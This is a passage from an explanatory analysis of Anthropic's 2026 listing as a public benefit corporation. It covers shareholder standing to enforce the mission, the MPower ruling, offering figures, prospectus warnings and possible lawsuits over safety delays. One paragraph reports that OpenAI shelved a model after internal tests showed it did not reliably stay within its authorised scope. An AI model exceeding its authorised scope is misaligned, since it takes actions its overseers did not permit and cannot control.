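Only shareholders who hold enough shares, alone or together, can sue to enforce the balancing duty. The minimum is 2% of the shares at an unlisted PBC, and the lesser of 2% of the shares or $2 million worth of shares at a listed one.

At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million buys 24,097 shares, compared with 17,938 at the first trading price of $111.50. Two percent of the 13.22 billion shares outstanding after the offering would be about 264 million shares, worth $21.9 billion at the offering price, or about 11,000 times the $2 million alternative.

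A listing would make the same difference at OpenAI. While the company remains private, a shareholder needs 2% of its stock to qualify, or about $25 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. After a listing, a moderately wealthy family could qualify.

The right to sue under the statute depends on share ownership rather than voting power, so Amazon and Google could sue Anthropic's directors even though neither company can vote in director elections. The planned Public Benefit Fund would also qualify if it received 5% of the stock, and it would have more reason than most shareholders to care about the mission. The Long-Term Benefit Trust apparently could not sue by itself, because its single share is neither 2% of the total nor worth $2 million, so it would have to act through the directors it elects.

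The people the company is supposed to benefit cannot sue under this rule. Under the statute, directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit. This limit has a practical purpose, because Anthropic's stated beneficiary is humanity, and if everyone could sue, the board would face endless claims from people who wanted opposite things. But it leaves enforcement to investors, who may prefer profit to the public benefit. A shareholder who thinks the board spends too much on safety has the same right to sue as one who thinks it spends too little.

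#### The MPower ruling

Few court decisions interpret these rules. Etsy, the online marketplace, gave legal uncertainty as one reason for not becoming a PBC in 2017, according to CNA. The first ruling on PBC directors' duties in a sale of control came on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, which concerned MPower Financing, a lender to international students.

MPower urgently needed cash to satisfy its lenders. Two of them, together holding about $109 million of its debt, offered $20 million of new financing in return for the right to convert the debt into shares at about $2.25 each. Investors had valued the shares at $15.50 in 2021. Full conversion would give the two lenders about 85% of the company. A committee of three independent directors, with its own lawyers and financial adviser, approved the deal without a shareholder vote, and minority shareholders sued.

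Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price reasonably available when they sell control. The judge held that this duty, known as *Revlon*, does not apply to a PBC because it conflicts with the PBC's duty to balance. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Addresses Whether Revlon Applies To PBCs* explains that the judge left open whether courts should review a PBC's balancing more closely than an ordinary business decision. He did not have to decide because the shareholders conceded that the committee was disinterested, and they had not alleged enough to suggest that it was uninformed.

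Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, compares public benefit corporations (PBCs) with Twitter in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. He says Elon Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner, whereas directors of a PBC could have refused.

The same freedom lets a PBC's board accept a low price, as MPower's did. The ruling is also a weak guide to disputes over AI safety, because the shareholders complained about dilution and nobody argued that the board had given up profit to help students. No Delaware court has yet decided how much money a PBC may give up for its mission, or how badly it can neglect that mission before a court intervenes.

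### How Anthropic listed

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026 and published its prospectus on 26 October. Its roadshow, the series of meetings at which a company presents its shares to investors, began on 10 November, 15 days after the prospectus was published, which is the shortest gap the rules allow. Anthropic set the price on 18 November, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and the shares began trading the next day. *Anthropic IPO* (Bercea, 2026), an investor guide on the personal finance site Financer, gives these dates and the share counts from the final prospectus.

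Press reports put the money raised at $81.3 billion or $107.3 billion, and Anthropic later gave a figure of $119.5 billion. The totals differ only in what they include.

| Part of the sale | Shares | Value at $83 | Who received the money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Class A shares | 956.35 million | $79.4 billion | Anthropic |
| Founders' Class A shares | 23.65 million | $2.0 billion | The seven founders |
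| Private sale of Class N shares | 313.25 million | $26.0 billion | Anthropic |
| Underwriters' option | 147 million | $12.2 billion | Anthropic |

The first two rows add up to the $81.3 billion public offering. The private sale brings the total to $107.3 billion, and the option brings it to $119.5 billion, of which Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees. The price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion counting only outstanding shares, or $1.5 trillion including employees' options and other promised shares.

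Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that investors asked for nearly seven times the shares available. That demand gives no sign that the mission put buyers off, although shareholders generally dislike the PBC form because it gives the board more power than it gives them, according to Boston 25 News. Anthropic might have got a higher price as an ordinary company, but nobody can observe that.

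### What Anthropic warned buyers about

The prospectus calls the mission Anthropic's "Company Purpose", a phrase that appears 42 times in 318 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Anthropic also wrote that it could not assure buyers it would achieve that purpose. According to CNA, it warned that the board may favor the mission when it conflicts with shareholders' interests. Someone who bought shares after reading this would struggle to claim later that Anthropic had promised to put profit first.

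Mowshowitz made the opposite complaint, that Anthropic played down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, a board that later made a very expensive safety decision could surprise investors despite the warnings. A general warning about conflicts covers much of that risk, but it would not excuse hiding a specific delay the company had already decided on.

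Anthropic warned that its founder-control structure could discourage takeover bids and deprive shareholders of the chance to sell at a premium. The Los Angeles Times reports that the founders' Class F share lasts until about three years after fewer than three founders remain, so one or two people could control most of the general vote for a few years.

The warnings about suppliers cover sales as well as chips. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and the company said their owners could favour competing models on price, placement or access to computing. It also warned that some suppliers rely on borrowed money. If that money became scarce, "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered", according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). Anthropic's commitments had reached about $900.9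 billion by then, so it could owe large sums to some suppliers while waiting for others to deliver.

In early 2026 the US Department of War suggested that it could force Anthropic to drop its restrictions on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic defended the restrictions at some risk to its business, and its prospectus later warned buyers that disputes like this could reduce revenue. The department also designated the company a supply-chain risk, but a federal court held in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to the timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

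### What OpenAI has not yet disclosed

OpenAI had confidentially filed a draft prospectus by June 2026, but the draft was still not public when Anthropic listed. Axios had expected it to be public by then, which would have let investors compare the two companies. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report that OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI delayed the listing to address safety concerns, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic IPO: AI firm prices shares at $83*. That explanation fits with the company's decision in September to shelve a model, but there are other possible reasons. In June OpenAI had said some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company, and AI stocks were falling in November.

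Outsiders learn very little from a confidential filing. OpenAI has not published audited accounts, a list of its shareholders after the March 2026 round, or its full contracts with Microsoft and Amazon. It also has not explained how its board approved deals with companies in which Altman has a stake. A public prospectus would have to cover most of this, although OpenAI may redact some confidential contract terms. The prospectus should also specify what voting rights new shareholders would get, since only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint the directors.

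### If investors say a safety delay cost them money

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a useful case for testing this claim. CNA reported that the company had scrapped the release of its latest model on 28 September 2026 amid security concerns. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. No investor is known to have sued over the decision, and OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded.

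Suppose OpenAI's directors shelved a model, citing safety, and a shareholder calculated that the decision had cost the company $4 billion in profit. A claim that the directors had breached their duty would probably fail early, because OpenAI's charter requires them to consider only the mission on safety and security questions, so they were not allowed to take the lost profit into account. The shareholder would have to show that safety was a pretext, for example that the directors had shelved the model to protect another product.

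Anthropic's directors could take the $4 billion into account, and a claimant would need to show that they were uninformed, had a personal interest, or made a choice no sensible person would approve. A board that had read and discussed failed test results would be in a strong position. Directors of an ordinary company would probably win too, because a model that exceeds its authority can lead to lawsuits and drive away customers.

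The shareholder would have a stronger claim based on what the company said before the delay. Suppose a listed company's prospectus took effect on 1 September and stated that a new model was on schedule for October. The company shelves the model on 28 September, and its shares fall from $100 to $80. If the model had failed its tests on 20 August, and the company knew that this put the October date in doubt, the statement was probably misleading when it took effect. People who bought at $100 in the offering could then claim up to $20 a share under Section 11. If the model failed its tests on 10 September instead, the prospectus was accurate when it took effect, and the claim fails.

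In both versions, the directors may have been right to shelve the model. A company can therefore defend an expensive safety decision and still lose a lawsuit because it told investors too late. Boards should record when test results arrived, who saw them, and what the company was telling investors at the time.

### If investors say safety promises were overstated

A claim that a company misled investors depends mostly on how specific its promise was. Anthropic's statement that it strives "to help bring humanity safely" into an era of transformative AI is an aspiration, which courts rarely find material. An opinion, such as a belief that safeguards are adequate, is riskier. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare* (2015), an opinion can mislead if the speaker does not hold it or omits facts that undercut the basis a reasonable investor would expect it to have. A company that called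 its safeguards adequate while ignoring its own security team's written objections could be liable.

A statement of fact is the easiest kind to test. Suppose an AI company states in its prospectus that it completes a named set of tests before every release, and then sells 1.1 billion shares at $83. A year later, documents reveal that before the offering it had released one model without finishing the tests, and the shares fall to $70. Each buyer in the offering could claim up to $13 a share. If the company proved that $4 of the fall came from a general decline in AI stocks, the maximum would drop to $9 a share, or about $10 billion in total if every share qualified. The real amount would be lower, because many buyers would have sold earlier or would be unable to trace their shares to the offering.

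The buyers would need to show that the statement was false and that a reasonable investor would have cared, but not that the model harmed anyone. The company might reply that the missing test was trivial, but that defence would be awkward after it had told customers, regulators and employees that its testing set it apart.

If the company kept its promise until the offering and started skipping tests six months later, the prospectus was true when it took effect. Buyers would then have to find a later false statement, perhaps in a model's published safety report, and prove under Rule 10b-5 that the company made it deliberately or recklessly.

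The two examples give lawyers a reason to keep safety promises vague. A company that publishes exact tests and deadlines takes on much more legal risk than one that says only that it takes safety seriously, because investors can check specific statements and sue over them. An assessor who finds detailed commitments in a prospectus should therefore give the company some credit for making them, then check whether it kept them.

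### Whether a listing protects or weakens the mission

A listed company must disclose facts that a private company can keep to itself. Before October 2026, outsiders had to piece together Anthropic's finances and founder control from leaks and state records. They now have audited accounts and will get quarterly reports, and directors can be personally liable for errors in the prospectus. Buyers can also demand changes before they invest, as they did at WeWork. The threshold for suing over the balancing duty is also much lower, which gives mission-minded shareholders a right that few of them had before.

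But most of this discipline concerns money. Accountants check a company's revenue, but nobody has to check its claim to benefit humanity. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She wondered whether competition from Chinese models with fewer restrictions would lead American companies to loosen theirs.

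Google is the usual cautionary example. It featured its motto "Don't be evil" in its 2004 prospectus, and the Los Angeles Times notes that within eight years regulators had twice accused it of violating users' privacy. Google settled both cases without admitting wrongdoing. Unlike Anthropic's purpose, which is in its charter, the motto was not legally binding. But the legal difference is smaller than it seems, because the charter's wording is broad and its beneficiaries cannot sue.

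Shareholders cannot vote out Anthropic's founders over a falling share price, but one way the market can still put pressure on the company is through its need for capital. Its cash and short-term investments in June plus the proceeds of the offering come to about $249 billion, while it has committed to spend more than $450 billion on computing by 2030. Customers will pay for part of that. If Anthropic has to sell more shares to cover the rest, a lower share price means it must give up more of the company to raise the same amount.

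A listing also gives employees' shares a price they can check every day, and a safety delay could visibly reduce it. Employees can face this financial pressure without a listing, though. OpenAI's staff had money at stake in November 2023 because they were about to sell shares privately. A listing may even reduce the pressure eventually, since an employee who has sold most of their stock has less to lose from a delay than one whose entire wealth depends on the next funding round.

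A listing probably makes it harder for a company to lie about its mission but does little to stop the company from slowly neglecting it. The pressure from staff wealth should be strongest while employees and early investors are waiting to sell. Anthropic's restrictions on selling lift in stages. Up to 1.3 billion shares become free to sell between 15 December 2026 and 2 February 2027, and most of the founders' shares do by November 2027. If the board delayed an important model for safety reasons just before one of those dates, that would be good evidence that the mission can still outweigh the share price.
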